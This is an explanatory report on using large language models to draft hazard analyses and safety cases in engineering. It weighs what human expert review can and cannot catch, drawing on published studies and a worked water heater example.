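# Human expert review in AI-assisted safety engineering: what it can and cannot catch

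## What safety engineers produce and what it means to review it

Safety engineers work out how a system could hurt people, then change the system or the way people use it before anyone is hurt. They work on cars, aircraft, chemical plants, medical devices and nuclear reactors. They mostly produce documents: analyses of what could go wrong, requirements that follow from those analyses, and a written case that the finished system is safe enough to use.

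Since about 2023, researchers and companies have tried using large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to write first drafts of such documents. In nearly every published method, a human expert checks the result. It is still unclear how much protection this check gives, and most of the direct evidence comes from small studies of older models.

### From a hazard to a safety case

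A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions and that engineers can do something about. A hazard analysis is a structured search for hazards, their causes and the measures against them. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a nuclear power plant. Whether people die after a release of radioactive material may depend on the wind and on where the nearest city is. The plant's designers can't control the wind and can rarely control where the city is, so they treat the release as the hazard.

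Engineers turn a hazard into a requirement mostly by reversing the statement. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must keep minimum separation". They add another requirement that any violation be detected and the aircraft kept from colliding. Engineers number these statements and note beside each one which statement it came from, so that a reader can trace any requirement back to a hazard and then to the harm that hazard could cause.

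The safety case builds on all of this. It is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of that argument is usually that the engineers found the hazards and that tests or calculations show each requirement is met.

If nobody records a hazard at the start of this chain, nobody writes a requirement or designs a test for it, and it doesn't appear in the safety case. The documents can all be consistent with one another and still omit a hazard that could kill someone.

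No procedure fully guards against this, because the quality of the search depends on the people doing it. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, says in its *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* that the analysis depends on good judgement. The guidelines, written for plants that handle dangerous chemicals, recommend a team that knows the maintenance, the alarms and how people actually perform the work, with at least one member who is familiar with the specific process. They also recommend writing down the assumptions so that the reviewer understands them as well as the team does.

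### Four methods

Engineers usually follow an established method, and four methods account for most of the work with language models so far.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts with a model of how controllers send commands to a process and get feedback from it. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard when given, withheld, mistimed, or applied for the wrong duration, and then works out what could cause each one. Because the analyst examines commands as well as broken parts, STPA can find accidents in which every component worked properly.

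In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team applies guide words such as "more" or "none" to each part of a process. For example, applying "more" to temperature prompts the team to ask how the process could run hotter than intended and what would happen if it did. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this a systematic brainstorming technique in its guidance on quality risk management. The technique is based on the theory that problems come from deviations from the intended design or operation.

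FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) is a table of how each component can fail and what happens as a result. An extended version rates each failure's severity, probability and ease of detection, then combines the ratings into a score for ranking the failures.

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is the automotive method, defined in the standard ISO 26262. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the driving situation arises) and controllability (how well the driver or others could still avoid the harm). A fixed table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how strict the later requirements are. The team also writes a safety goal for the event. Assigning the ratings takes judgment. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFARI*, a language-model benchmark built from 3,000 industrial HARA cases,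 that a plausible description of a hazard can still lead to a wrong controllability rating and therefore a wrong ASIL.

### The water heater

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, tried using ChatGPT to analyze hazards in a simple water heater. Water flows into and out of a tank at the same rate. A sensor reports the water temperature to a controller, which tries to hold it at a setpoint by sending a continuous "enable" signal to a heating element. The element heats the water for as long as the signal lasts. The incoming water can be anywhere between 5 and 60 °C, and the surroundings stay above freezing. The only hazard, H-1, is that the water flowing out of the tank is hotter than 90 °C. Larger versions of the system add valves on the inflow and outflow, and then a second feedback loop such as a heat exchanger.

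Diemert and Weber describe the system only as a "simple" water heater. This report adds the household setting, and any later details beyond the set-up above, for illustration.

Here are two unsafe control actions for it, written out in full:

- UCA-1: The controller provides the enable signal while the water in the tank is already at 90 °C (leads to H-1).
- UCA-2: The controller keeps providing the enable signal for too long after the water in the tank has reached the setpoint (leads to H-1).

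Each has the five parts that Leveson and Thomas require: the controller, the way the command is unsafe, the command itself, the context, and the hazard. Analysts most often get the context wrong. "The controller provides the enable signal, resulting in a scald" gives a result instead of a context. Nobody can write a requirement from it, because the controller must provide the signal at some point to heat the water. "The controller provides the enable signal when it wrongly believes the water is cold" is also incorrect, because the wrong belief is a cause of the unsafe command. Causes belong in the next step, where the analyst asks why UCA-1 might happen and records, for example, that the temperature sensor reads low.

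Engineers turn UCA-1 into a requirement by negating it: the controller must not provide the enable signal while the tank water is at 90 °C or above. A test can show whether the controller meets this requirement when the sensor works. The entry about the sensor reading low leads to a different requirement, perhaps for a separate cut-out that does not depend on that sensor. If that entry is missing, a heater can pass the test for UCA-1 and still scald someone.

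### What language models now draft

Models have now drafted most of the documents described so far. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) lists studies in which they produced FMEA tables for cars, HAZOP reports for process plants, and fault trees, which diagram the combinations of failures that can cause a single bad event. Other groups have used models to match hazards to regulations, according to *ARGOS* (2026), and to challenge safety cases by proposing counter-arguments that the engineers must then answer.

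AI assistance is attractive in STPA because even a small system can produce a long list of items to analyse. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a system with 5 components and 20 commands can have up to 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. Each command can be unsafe in four ways, and each unsafe control action can have four types of scenario. In their workflow, people write the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. GPT-4o receives all of this, including the diagram, and returns unsafe control actions or scenarios, 50 per request in their experiments. An engineer then dismisses the ones that do not fit the system and adds others.

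Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used the model at an earlier stage of the work. For an app that recommends hiking trails, they had GPT-4o suggest who might be affected, what those people stood to lose, and which hazards could lead to those losses. The model could complete this step in a few minutes for under two dollars, and it produced 1,159 hazards. It then helped merge them into 50 under human supervision. A person cannot review 1,159 hazards in a few minutes, so most of the effort in such an analysis now goes into checking.

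Engineers have relied on software tools for decades, so it is fair to ask why an AI tool should need a different kind of scrutiny. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, is deterministic, which means the same input with the same settings gives the same output. The definition of the programming language also determines whether that output is right. A team can therefore run a large set of test programs through the compiler and count the failures. Results like these make tool qualification possible. Tool qualification is the evidence that a safety standard demands before engineers may rely on a software tool's output.

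A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Diemert and Weber recorded the first answer to each question and did not regenerate any. Wu and colleagues set the randomness low wherever the model allowed it, which makes the answers more consistent, but they can still be wrong.

The harder problem is that nothing like a language definition settles whether a hazard analysis is right. Siddique argues that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for the same system, and that the right rating depends on where the system is used. An unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia. Before the system is in use, no one can verify that a list of its hazards is complete. Siddique concludes that tool qualification under the existing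 standards, which addresses deterministic correctness, is not enough for this kind of tool.

That seems right for the analysis as a whole, but some parts can be checked mechanically. A short script can confirm that a HARA draft gives the correct ASIL for its ratings, or that every unsafe control action cites a hazard. People still have to judge whether the ratings are sensible and whether any hazards are missing.

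### Three kinds of review

"An expert reviewed it" can mean quite different things. One is a technical check, in which a colleague who knows the system reads the draft, asks the author what a line means and corrects it on the spot. This is quick, and the colleague often has undocumented knowledge of the equipment. But the colleague is also likely to share the author's assumptions, and may leave no record of what they looked at.

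In a formal review, someone independent of the author checks the draft against stated criteria and writes down each finding, and the author must answer every one. This gives the project a reviewer who did not choose the draft's assumptions and a record that others can inspect later.

Independent assessors are even further from the analysis. An independent assessor is a person or body outside the project, such as a certification company, that judges whether the project's safety work is adequate. Assessors seldom repeat the analysis. They examine samples of it and check whether competent people did the work and whether the earlier reviews took place.

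Qualified reviewers can disagree even about work that has already been reviewed. The HARA cases that Wu and colleagues collected came from workshops of certified engineers and had already passed peer review inside the companies. Two functional-safety engineers then independently reviewed every case for the benchmark. They agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

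An engineer who checks a model's draft is doing at most a colleague's check. In the workflow of Raeisdanaei and colleagues, the engineer dismisses bad entries and also adds new ones, and so becomes an author of the result. If the project's rules require an independent review, somebody else still has to do it. A manager who counts the engineer's check as the independent review has removed a layer of checking that the project had before it adopted the tool.

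### Errors in the draft and errors by the reviewer

A misstatement is something wrong in a draft analysis. Diemert and Weber got one when they asked ChatGPT whether opening the inflow valve too early in the largest version of their heater could push the outgoing water above 90 °C. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but added that the inflow valve does not affect the temperature of the outgoing water. That is false, because incoming cold water cools the tank. A reviewer who knows how a tank behaves can find that sentence and delete it.

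A gap is something that belongs in an analysis but is missing from it. Diemert and Weber ended their description of the heater by telling ChatGPT that there were "no more dangerous events" besides overheating. In early trials without that line, ChatGPT's answers also included other dangers, such as the water in the tank freezing. Adding the line was enough to exclude freezing from the answers.

The set-up assumes that the heater's surroundings stay above 0 °C, so leaving out freezing is defensible. If the same heater were in a holiday house whose owners turn the heating off in January, the analysis should include freezing. The draft would look the same in both cases, so only a reviewer who knows both the assumption and the house can tell whether something is missing.

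Misstatements and gaps are faults in a document. Two further terms, from research on automation bias (the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence), describe what a person does with the document. A commission error is following wrong machine advice. Suppose an engineer has noted that closing the inflow valve while the heating element is on could overheat the water. She makes a commission error if she then reads in the draft that the valve does not affect the temperature and deletes her note.

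An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the same engineer gets a table for the holiday house in which every row concerns overheating. She checks each row, finds them all correct and signs. If she had started with an empty page, she would have asked about frost in winter. If she would never have thought of frost anyway, the gap is just as dangerous, but it is not an omission error because the tool did not cause her to miss it.

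One kind of fault can turn into the other during a project, so misstatements do not always lead to commission errors, or gaps to omission errors. Suppose the engineer asks a model whether the controller could hold the enable signal on for too long, and the model wrongly answers that this is harmless. This answer is a misstatement. The engineer makes a commission error by believing it and leaves UCA-2 out of her table. The independent reviewer receives only the table, where the error is now a missing row rather than a false statement. Unless the engineer kept her exchange with the model, there is no record that anyone asked the question.

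## Why the expert is kept, and how strong the reasons are

Five main arguments support keeping an expert in the process. Nobody can verify that a list of hazards is complete before the system is in use. The right severity rating depends on the setting, which the tool may have little information about. Someone must be accountable for the result. An organisation learns about its risks by analysing them. A second model that checks the first may miss the same things.

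These arguments vary in strength, and they don't all support the same role for the expert. Most support having an expert review the work, but the argument about understanding supports a role closer to writing it.

### Nobody can confirm that a list is complete

Researchers can give a model a set of programming problems and count how many it solves. Siddique sees three barriers to doing the same for hazard analysis: the right answer depends on context, competent experts disagree, and nobody can verify completeness in advance.

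Completeness is the hardest of these to overcome. Some kinds of failure only appear in an accident, often years after the engineers settled the design. Companies could learn from one another's accidents, but Siddique notes that they usually keep their incident databases closed because of liability and intellectual property.

This is a good reason not to accept a tool's list as complete, but a weaker reason to trust an expert, because nobody can verify that the expert's list is complete either. A reviewer's contribution depends on how good experts are at noticing what is missing, and the evidence suggests they are not very good at it.

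### How consistent experts are without a tool

Siddique gives no data for his claim that five engineers will draw five different fault trees. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) provides some, from two teams at two English teaching hospitals. Each team had carried out an FMEA of the same process of prescribing, giving and monitoring two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams belonged to the same hospital trust, included several professions, followed the same steps and worked separately.

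In *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (2012), Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber report that two teams drew similar maps of the same process but found different failures and scored them very differently. Each team listed 50 potential failures, and only 17 were on both lists. Together they listed 83 different failures, so each team alone found about 60% of the total.

Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with three years of the trust's incident reports. The teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported kind of failure, which neither team had listed. The researchers also asked 56 other staff to comment on the results. Only three did, but one, a senior doctor, pointed out that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's age and weight.

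The 13 out of 22 is a rough guide at best, because the numbers are small and come from one hospital trust, and staff report only some of what goes wrong. A drug round is also quite different from a braking system. Still, the teams were hospital staff analysing hospital work, and they missed a failure that their colleagues kept reporting.

This is the strongest objection to keeping the expert for the sake of completeness. If two competent teams overlap this little, a company that lets a tool write the first draft isn't giving up a reliable standard. But a second search can add a lot, since the second team found 33 failures that the first had missed. An expert who reviews a tool's draft could provide that second search if they look for missing failures and don't just read what is there.

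Adding more people with the same background may not be enough, because both teams missed the omitted doses. Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams need sources of information besides their own experience. In this case, the teams would have found the omitted doses by checking the trust's own incident database.

FMEA scoring produces an unsound ranking even when an expert or a language model applies it carefully. The team multiplies three ratings, for severity, probability and detection, each usually from 1 to 10. A failure rated 3 for severity and 8 for both probability and detection scores 192. So does one rated 8 for severity, 3 for probability and 8 for detection, although it does far more harm when it happens. Shebl and colleagues object that the ratings only put failures in order. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning.

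### The right rating depends on the setting

In Siddique's example, a robot that helps care for elderly people moves its arm unexpectedly. He considers this failure in a factory, a home and a rehabilitation clinic. He rates the severity as high in the clinic, where patients have limited mobility. It is worse still in the home, because someone with dementia may not respond to a warning signal. Each rating is right for its setting, even though the failure is the same.

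To explain why a tool might get this wrong, he divides competence in safety engineering into five dimensions:

- Domain knowledge: the physics of the system, how its parts interact and how failures spread.
- Standards expertise: which safety standards apply and how approval works.
- Operational experience: how systems really fail, learned from investigating incidents and fixing systems in service.
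- Contextual understanding: how the severity of the same failure changes with the place, the users and the available safeguards.
- Judgement: a sense of risk that people develop by making predictions and seeing how they turn out.

Siddique thinks models do well at work that mostly needs knowledge of standards but fall short on experience, context and judgement. He doubts that giving a model more documents would close the gap, because people develop these abilities through years of feedback from real consequences. He leaves open whether an AI system could ever approximate them.

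This is a framework, not a measurement, and it seems too pessimistic about context. If an engineer writes in the prompt that the robot will live with someone who has dementia, a model can take that into account. Most experts can also agree on a rating once the situation is specified. For example, the two engineers who reviewed Wu and colleagues' automotive cases agreed on most of the annotations. But they were checking work that had already passed peer review, and it is easier to agree with an existing rating than to arrive at the same one independently. The hospital teams started from scratch, and their scores differed widely.

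The argument is strongest for facts that nobody wrote down. The description of the water heater doesn't include the fact that the owners of the holiday house turn the heating off in January. An engineer might know this because she asked them. A tool could also generate the question, but somebody who knows the house would have to answer it.

Siddique's five dimensions are also useful for choosing a reviewer, since few people are strong in all of them. His example is a compliance specialist who knows ISO 26262 by heart but doesn't understand vehicle control systems well enough to recognise a new kind of failure. That person is probably a poor choice as the only reviewer of a model's draft, because the model is also strongest on the standard. A maintenance engineer who has hardly opened the standard might find more problems.

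### What automatic checks can cover

One reason to automate some of the review is that safety cases can be very long, and software can at least apply the same check to every page. A safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs as Judges*. They add that reviewers of a document that large may end up checking its presentation instead of its argument.

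*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that checks its own drafts. A language model first proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and way the command can be unsafe. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. The code also creates a slot for a safety constraint against each unsafe control action, so the model can't accidentally omit one.

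Eight automatic checks then look for faults such as vague words ("adequate", "timely"), standards that the tool can't match to a reference list, and claims that the analysis is complete. If they find an error, the tool won't produce a PDF or email the report until the engineer fixes it or writes a justification for overriding the block. The engineer can always open the failing draft.

The tool also gives the model written rules, which seem to help. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 prompts designed to provoke faults such as invented citations. With the rules, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, although the researchers devised the scoring scheme themselves.

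The slots cover every command in the control structure, but the model proposed that structure and could have left something out. If the structure for the water heater omits the owners, there are no slots for their actions, and a check for empty slots will still pass. None of the eight checks establishes that the hazards are the right ones or that a severity rating is sensible.

The depth of analysis also varies a great deal between models. Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. With the same tool and the same rules, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. When eight of another model's replies were cut off, the tool recorded those entries as "not applicable". An auditor can trace this in the log, but an engineer who reads only the table might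 take them to mean that nothing could go wrong there.

No practising safety engineers scored these analyses. Tetteh and colleagues say they keep a qualified reviewer because the tool can still miss field-specific failures or assign the wrong severity.

Yu and colleagues asked four language models to review four assurance cases that people had written. "Assurance case" is the general term for safety cases and similar arguments about, for example, security. The review criteria came from the standard for goal structuring notation, a common way of drawing such arguments. The criteria cover whether a reader can follow each claim to its evidence, whether the structure is sound, whether the wording is clear and complete, and whether the argument is convincing. Different prompts and repeated runs produced 960 reviews, and one of the researchers rated all of them.

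When the prompts set out the steps of a review, the results were often informative. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that a safety case for a pain-relief pump gave no evidence or further argument for its claim to have dealt with overinfusion. A project team would want to know about this gap before an assessor found it.

But all four models sometimes made things up, such as references to parts of the argument that didn't exist. They also failed to list every duplicate label when asked, which a few lines of ordinary code could do without error. Their overall verdicts were not much use either. Each model scored the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), and the averages were all between 2.5 and 3.75, but on individual cases the models agreed only about as often as expected by chance (Fleiss' kappa ranged from -0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

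The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. A harder problem is that the researchers had no list of the real faults, so they could judge whether a review was informative but not what share of the faults it had found. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the reviews.

A sensible division of work for now is to use code to check the form of the analysis and models to flag claims that seem to lack support. People would still decide whether the control structure matches the real system, whether the hazards and ratings are right, and whether the evidence supports the argument's conclusions.

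### Two models can miss the same thing

A second model is only useful as a check if it catches what the first one missed. An experiment by Tetteh and colleagues gives some indication of how often that happens. They had four models analyse the STPA tool itself, then searched the results by keyword for signs of 21 principles they wanted analyses to follow. Claude Sonnet 4 covered 17 of them. The other three models covered 9, 12 and 15, all among those 17, so all four models missed the same four principles.

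This is weak evidence about hazards because it comes from one system and a keyword search can miss a principle that a model expressed in other words. When GPT-4o judged a related set of analyses against the principles, it agreed only moderately with the keyword search (kappa of 0.39). But the result shows that adding models from other companies does not necessarily increase coverage.

Models may share blind spots because they were trained on similar text or because they received the same system description. One line in Diemert and Weber's description led ChatGPT to omit freezing from its answers. The same line could lead a second model to omit it too, as it could a human reviewer with no other information.

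Comparing several models can also produce false disagreements. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool reported total disagreement between models because they had given the same controllers different names. The current version compares the words in each entry, but it still misses many matches where two models phrase the same point differently. An engineer therefore has to check whether a reported disagreement is real. Even when the models agree, the list may be incomplete.

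The argument from shared blind spots supports using a checker with different information from the drafter. People can share blind spots with each other, as the hospital teams did, and with the tool. In Siddique's model, which uses illustrative values, people and an AI system work separately, and nearly everything missed comes from blind spots they share. An expert who has worked on the real system is often the easiest source of different information to find. A list of past incidents or a conversation with the people who will use the system would also help.

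### Someone has to answer for the result

In UK nuclear power, the company that holds the licence is responsible for the safety case, as Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) describe in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute. Under the regulator's principles, "dutyholders must demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards". The people who do the licensing work must be suitably qualified and experienced. Guerra and Khlaaf fear that relying heavily on AI-generated text would weaken this accountability and reduce oversight of decisions.

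A regulator can ask an engineer why she accepted a rating, and she can explain what she knew at the time. A comparable explanation is harder to get from a model. Tetteh and colleagues note that companies can change hosted models without notice, so even someone with a full record of the settings may not be able to reproduce the original answer.

This is a strong argument for putting a named person in charge, but it doesn't show that the person will catch anything. Tetteh and colleagues' tool stores the engineer's justification whenever she overrides a failed check, which would help an investigator find out who decided what. But the tool accepts any justification that isn't blank. A company that gave its responsible engineer one afternoon to check 400 rows would have someone to answer for the analysis, but she could do little to improve it. To do the job properly, she would need enough time,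 knowledge of the system and the authority to refuse to sign.

### Understanding comes from doing the analysis

AI companies and nuclear suppliers have proposed using language models to draft licensing documents because they see licensing as a bottleneck. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that this misunderstands what the documents are for, because writing them is a way to make sure that the people responsible for the risks understand and control those risks. As they write, engineers work out what could go wrong, compare possible designs, and learn to explain why the chosen one is safe. If a model writes the documents, the company may complete them without its engineers gaining that understanding.

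Guerra and Khlaaf cite a Microsoft presentation in which the user asks an OpenAI model to describe a diagram of an intake well from a licence renewal application. They point out that nobody who needed this explained would be allowed to work on a nuclear licence. That's fair, although we can't learn much from a demonstration about how a qualified engineer would use the tool.

The hospital study gives the argument some support. Shebl and colleagues doubted that the teams' lists of failures were valid, but still judged FMEA useful for helping a group map and understand a process. A researcher who followed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks saw the same main steps that the teams had mapped, so the teams had the process right even though their lists of failures had large gaps. The study did not test whether team members understood the process better afterwards.

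Direct evidence about AI is missing too. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a March 2025 literature review on language models and safety arguments by Graydon and Lehman of NASA. Graydon and Lehman found no studies of how automation affects the performance of people who supervise this work. The argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much an engineer learns from writing an analysis compared with reviewing one.

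This reason also doesn't apply to every page, because people learn little about a reactor by reformatting a table of permits. The same problem arises without AI when a company pays consultants to write its safety case and its own staff never work through the reasoning.

If the argument is right, it supports having experts write the analysis more than having them review it. An engineer who reads UCA-1 for the water heater learns that the controller must not send the enable signal when the water is at 90 °C. To write UCA-1 herself, she would first have to ask what the controller can do and when each command would be dangerous, and she might then ask what happens if the temperature sensor is wrong. A reviewer can ask the same questions, but she has little reason to when the row is already finished.

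The people who will run or modify the system should do the parts of the analysis that require thinking about the system, even when a tool could produce a decent version faster. An outside expert can't do this for them, because a consultant might find every error in a draft and still leave the plant's staff knowing no more about its hazards than before.

Managers should be careful about counting the hours saved on drafting, because drafting also taught staff about the system. Guerra and Khlaaf say that reviewing AI text carefully enough would probably take longer than writing the licensing documents without AI. They cite a finding that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. But programming is different work and the tools have changed since, so their claim about licensing is only a guess.

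When a draft already exists, a reviewer can recover some of the understanding by working through the reasoning again. One test is to put the draft away and explain why the heater needs a cut-out that doesn't depend on the temperature sensor. If the engineer responsible for the heater can't do this, she isn't ready to sign, even if every row of the draft is correct.

### Which reasons weaken as models improve

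The arguments about context and shared blind spots should partly weaken as models improve. When Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse itself, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together found three of the eight principles for governing such a tool, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 found all eight. Better models will probably also make better use of site records, user profiles and maintenance logs. Guerra and Khlaaf rely partly on the error rates of models such as GPT-4o, and that part of their case is quickly becoming outdated. The arguments still hold for information that nobody recorded and for any gaps that newer models share.

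Only lawmakers and regulators can change who is accountable for a system's safety, however good the model is.

The completeness argument doesn't weaken as the tool improves either, because no one can verify in advance that its list of hazards is complete. But the argument isn't specific to experts. If a tool regularly found more hazards than a team of engineers, it would make sense to use both for as long as the engineers kept finding hazards the tool had missed.

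The argument about understanding may even get stronger as the tools improve, because the reviewer has to think about the system less when the draft needs little correction. A plant could then have an excellent hazard analysis and nobody on shift who knows what to do when something happens that the analysis didn't cover.

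## Deciding which tasks go to the tool

Some steps of a hazard analysis need an engineer more than others. A model can renumber a table without knowing anything about the plant, but to rate how badly someone might be hurt, it needs to know who will be standing nearby. Published workflows therefore divide the steps among the engineer, the model and ordinary code, though they differ in which steps they assign to each.

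### Automating the whole analysis

In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* (2024), Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues gave GPT-4 as much of the work as they could. The team, from Volvo Cars, the software company Zenseact and two Swedish universities, built a pipeline that carries out an automotive HARA with no human involvement until the final table is ready. Its only input is the item definition, a short description of what a vehicle function does and how it interacts with the driver and the surroundings.

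The pipeline uses six prompts:

1. List the ways the function can malfunction.
2. Create 20 different road layouts, varying things like the number of lanes, the slope and the presence of bridges.
3. Take one malfunction and one road layout, add other road users from a generic list, and describe how someone could come to harm.
4. Rate the severity of each event from S0 (no harm) to S3, with a reason.
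5. Write a safety goal for each event rated above S0.
6. Sort the events into four groups and pick the five most representative of each.

Each prompt contains background and definitions, then the task, then a template for the answer. A Python script stores the answers and inserts them into later prompts. The script also pairs every malfunction with every road layout, because this step must cover every combination and takes no imagination. A full run takes less than a day, not counting the review. The prompts don't cover exposure or controllability, so the pipeline doesn't produce an ASIL.

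The researchers tested the pipeline on a function that steers a car around an obstacle. They had also considered automatic emergency braking, which has far more public documentation. When they asked the model about both functions without any instructions, it listed sensible hazards for braking but not for the newer steering function. A good demonstration on a familiar system may therefore be weak evidence of how well a tool will do on a new one.

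A HARA normally gets a verification review, which checks the technical content, and a confirmation review, which checks the process. In *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2024), nine experts from three companies reviewed 20 of the events. They received the item definition, the analysis, a comment form and a ten-question checklist based on ISO 26262. They didn't know whether a person or a model had done the work. Each expert then explained their comments in a meeting and gave an overall judgement on each question before learning that a model was involved.

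Reviewing only at the end is efficient, but by then an early mistake has affected every later step. If the first prompt misses a malfunction, the pipeline never pairs it with a road layout or writes a safety goal for it. One reviewer found it hard to tell how the scenarios had been chosen or whether they were complete.

In a later trial at a car company, engineers supplied the malfunctions and scenarios, and the model worked from those. That seems a better division of work, because the engineers controlled the steps that the rest depended on.

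### The system description

The Hazard Identification Tool (HIT) from Fraunhofer, a German applied research organisation, puts the first check much earlier. As SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes, the engineer writes a short account of the system and its setting, and the model expands this into a system description and a list of requirements for what the system should do. The engineer reviews both before the tool generates any hazards.

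The model then proposes hazards as short entries in a fixed format. To ground them, the tool searches a collection of safety knowledge and adds relevant passages to the prompt. To improve the search, the model first writes a hypothetical document, and the tool looks for real text that resembles it.

Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a sister tool, AS-PHALT, that works in a similar way. It guides the model with hazard categories based on safety standards. The engineer removes duplicates, flags irrelevant entries and refines the hazard list over several rounds. The tool then proposes risk ratings and calculates a Safety Integrity Level, the industrial counterpart of an ASIL.

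Fraunhofer IKS argues that engineers can check fixed entries faster than long prose and compare them more easily between rounds. For the water heater, a table with separate columns for the command, the context and the hazard would show a missing context as an empty cell, which is harder to overlook than the same omission in a paragraph. Engineers would still have to check whether the filled cells are correct.

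Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety engineering support through generative AI and large language models* describes the institute's test case, an assembly station where a robot arm works beside a person. SafeTRANS reports, without figures, that the structured approach identified hazards better than an off-the-shelf model and took less expert effort than workshops. It was still less complete than the experts' own analysis. This makes it hard to accept the suggestion in Fraunhofer IKS's *AS-PHALT* that automating "routine" hazard identification will free experts for more complex decisions, because finding the hazards that the tool missed was presumably complex work too.

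The engineer should be responsible for the system description, even if a model improves the wording, because she can find out things that nobody has written down. The model can help by asking questions, and the rules in Tetteh and colleagues' tool require it to ask when a description is ambiguous.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The workflows differ most at this step. Raeisdanaei and colleagues leave the losses, hazards and control structure to people. In Diemert and Weber's workflow, the analyst supplies the system description and the losses, then asks the model whether particular conditions could contribute to a hazard. Hong and colleagues use the model to suggest losses and hazards, and Tetteh and colleagues also use it to draft the control structure.

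Keeping these tasks with the engineer takes relatively little time, because the lists are usually short. A system may have hundreds of possible causes but only eight hazards. An error in these lists is also serious, because every later step uses them.

A model can still help by suggesting people who might be affected or losses that the team hasn't considered. The engineer can quickly reject a bad suggestion. She should decide what goes on the final list, whether she asks for suggestions before or after drafting her own list.

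### Unsafe actions and their causes

The next step produces much longer lists, and it is easy to skip an item. Tetteh and colleagues' tool prevents this with slots that the model must fill or justify leaving empty, a technique that can be called enumeration by construction.

The simple water heater has one controller with one command, the enable signal. The code therefore creates four slots, one for each way the command can be unsafe, and a correct analysis would fill them like this:

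| Type of unsafe action | Entry for the enable signal |
|---|---|
| Not provided | Not applicable: withholding the signal can't heat the outgoing water above 90 °C. |
| Provided | UCA-1: The controller provides the signal while the tank water is already at 90 °C. |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Not applicable: giving the signal too early would mean heating water that is already hot, which UCA-1 covers. |
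| Stopped too soon or applied too long | UCA-2: The controller keeps providing the signal for too long after the water has reached the setpoint. |

Both "not applicable" entries depend on earlier decisions about the hazards and the design. In the holiday house, the engineer would add a second hazard, the tank water freezing. Withholding the signal on a January night would then be unsafe, so the first slot would need an entry. In the version of the heater with valves, giving the signal before opening the inflow valve could overheat standing water, so the third slot would need an entry. An engineer has to recheck the empty slots whenever the hazards or the design change.

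Enumeration can't reveal a missing controller. Suppose the heater also has a safety cut-out that interrupts the power and that the owner can reset by hand. If the owner resets it while the temperature sensor still reads low, the heater can overheat again. The correct control structure has three controllers with one command each (the enable signal, the interruption and the reset), which makes twelve slots.

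If the model leaves the owner out of the control structure, the code creates only eight slots, and the finished table gives no sign that four are missing. To find them, the engineer has to compare the control structure with the real heater and check who else can change what the heater does, such as the owner, the installer or the electricity supplier.

Tetteh and colleagues' tool goes straight from unsafe control actions to safety constraints, so it also has no slot for causes, such as a sensor that reads low. Raeisdanaei and colleagues do use the model to suggest causes, partly because there can be so many and partly because they think the model suits the question "what can go wrong?" They also hope it will counter the engineer's tendency to look for evidence that the design is safe.

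Suggesting possible causes of a failure seems a good use of a model, since the engineer usually loses only the time it takes to delete a poor suggestion. But she still has to add causes of her own, especially those she knows from maintaining the equipment.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

LASAR, a tool from another Fraunhofer institute, IESE, helps with the ratings in an automotive HARA. In *Towards LLM-augmented Situation Space Analysis for the Hazard and Risk Assessment*, Hillen, Helten and Reich (2024) say they want to keep engineers involved in every decision because the model's results aren't reliable enough to use on their own.

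Fraunhofer IESE's *LLM-Human Co-Engineering to increase efficiency of Safety Engineering Processes (HARA)* describes a tool that starts with a catalogue of driving situations. The model uses the system description and the vehicle's intended operating conditions to sort the situations into relevant and irrelevant ones, and the engineer checks the sorting. For each hazard in a situation, the model then proposes ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, with its reasoning and real-world examples. It also proposes a way to reduce the risk. The engineer changes or approves the proposal, and the tool copies the result into the HARA table.

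The engineers in the case study found the reasoning helpful. Fraunhofer IESE says they felt more confident in the quality of the analysis, but their confidence doesn't show whether the ratings were right.

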